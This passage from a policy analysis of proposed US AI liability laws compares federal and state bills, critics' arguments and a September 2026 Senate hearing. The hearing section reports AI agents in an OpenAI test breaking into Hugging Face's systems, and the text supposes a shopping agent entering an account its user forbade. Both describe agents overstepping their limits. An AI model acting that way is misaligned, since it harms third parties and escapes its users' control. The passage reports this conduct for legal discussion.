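Other proposals would protect developers that disclose enough about their systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from civil suits over errors its system makes while a professional, such as a doctor, is using it for a client. In return, the developer must publish the model's specification and document its known failures. The Act would therefore reward companies for publishing precise rules, which existing law can penalise. It would not protect the pump company from a suit by a patient who runs his own pump, because no professional is using the system for him.

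SB 3502 in Illinois would give companies weaker protection. It would presume a product is not defective if the company has tested it, disclosed foreseeable risks to users, reduced those risks "to the extent possible" and considered alternatives, among other conditions. Plaintiffs already have to prove a defect, so the presumption may add little. A company that could cheaply have made its assistant ask before cutting a dose would also struggle to show that it had reduced the risk as far as possible.

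Federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, could matter more than any liability shield. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. The House version covered civil liability rules written for AI but exempted general laws that treat AI systems like comparable products, so a statute such as New Jersey's would have been unenforceable, while an ordinary design defect suit could have gone ahead. An executive order cannot abolish state tort law by itself, but the one President Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and calls for federal legislation to override them.

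### The critics' arguments

Industry groups argue that the new bills duplicate existing law. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told Illinois legislators that bad actors can already be held liable under the state's fraud and negligence laws, and that AI systems should not count as products. The duplication argument is reasonable against SB 3502, whose test is close to negligence. It is weak against HB 5044 and A5607 because they would make companies pay even when they had not been negligent, and the main disagreement is whether companies should have to.

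In its letter opposing H 8052, TechNet (2026), which represents technology companies, contends that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive" to invest in safety. For most accidents the opposite is true, because a company that must pay for every injury saves money each time it prevents one. TechNet is more persuasive about open-source developers, who could be liable for a stranger's use of a model they gave away and have no revenue to pay damages with. It also objects that the bill treats statistical software as if it had intentions, and asks for defences based on reasonable care and recognised safety frameworks.

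Lanphear criticises the AI LEAD Act for relying on unsettled facts. Its findings state that teenagers died after a chatbot exploited them, although no court had found a company liable for such a death. The objection has some merit because the bill would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even over an earlier injury, though legislators need not wait for a verdict before they act. The sponsors reply, in a Senate Judiciary Committee handout, that the bill leaves companies free to choose their own safety measures.

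### The September hearing and the November elections

The Senate Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on 30 September, *Rogue AI* (2026), about agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

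Hawley, who chaired the hearing, described agents as "a product" whose makers should be responsible if they made it recklessly, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Liu quotes him as saying, "if you break it, you pay for it." The first rule would require showing recklessness, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, while the second would make a company liable however careful it had been. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that existing tort law might already apply, but urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. His rule would cover the pump user and the pedestrian but not PocketOS.

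Other Republicans on the panel mostly stressed competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. By the next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the federal hacking statute that the Ninth Circuit applied in *Amazon*. According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, and an operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss.

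The developer's test would fill part of the gap that *Amazon* left. If a shopping agent enters an account that its user told it to stay out of, perhaps nobody intended the access. Under the new bill, the victim would not have to prove that the developer intended the access, as long as it caused the kind of damage the bill covers.

A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.

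In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027, when Hawley will lose his chairmanship. The AI LEAD Act will have to be reintroduced, with a new Democratic sponsor because Durbin is retiring. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation is now much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Trump has urged Congress to hold back on regulation.

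### The bills compared

The table shows each proposal's position in early December 2026.

| Bill | Framing | Treatment of departures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Tool | Liability for careless design or warnings, broken promises or a defective condition. Covers most silent overrides, and any harmful override by a system sold as obedient. | In Senate committee; lapses in January 2027 |
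| Illinois SB 3502 | Tool | Unexpected behaviour counts as design, and the plaintiff must prove carelessness. | Introduced February 2026; no vote found |
| Illinois HB 5044 | Tool | Liability for injuries to users, apparently whether the chatbot obeyed or departed. | In House Rules Committee |
| New Jersey A5607 | Tool | Much the same as HB 5044. | In Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Tool | No defence that the model acted contrary to its design. Overrides that a person cannot practically reverse count against the developer. | Published July 2026; no enactment found |
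| Rhode Island H 8052 | Agent | Liability if the departure would have been wrongful in a person. Obeying the user is outside the bill. | No step found after introduction; needs reintroduction |
| RISE Act | Tool, with a professional in charge | Protects developers that disclose how the system behaves and fails. | Introduced June 2025; lapses in January 2027 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Mixed: a product that can hack | Covers hacking that the developer should have foreseen and guarded against, even if nobody intended it. | Introduced by 1 October 2026; lapses in January 2027 |
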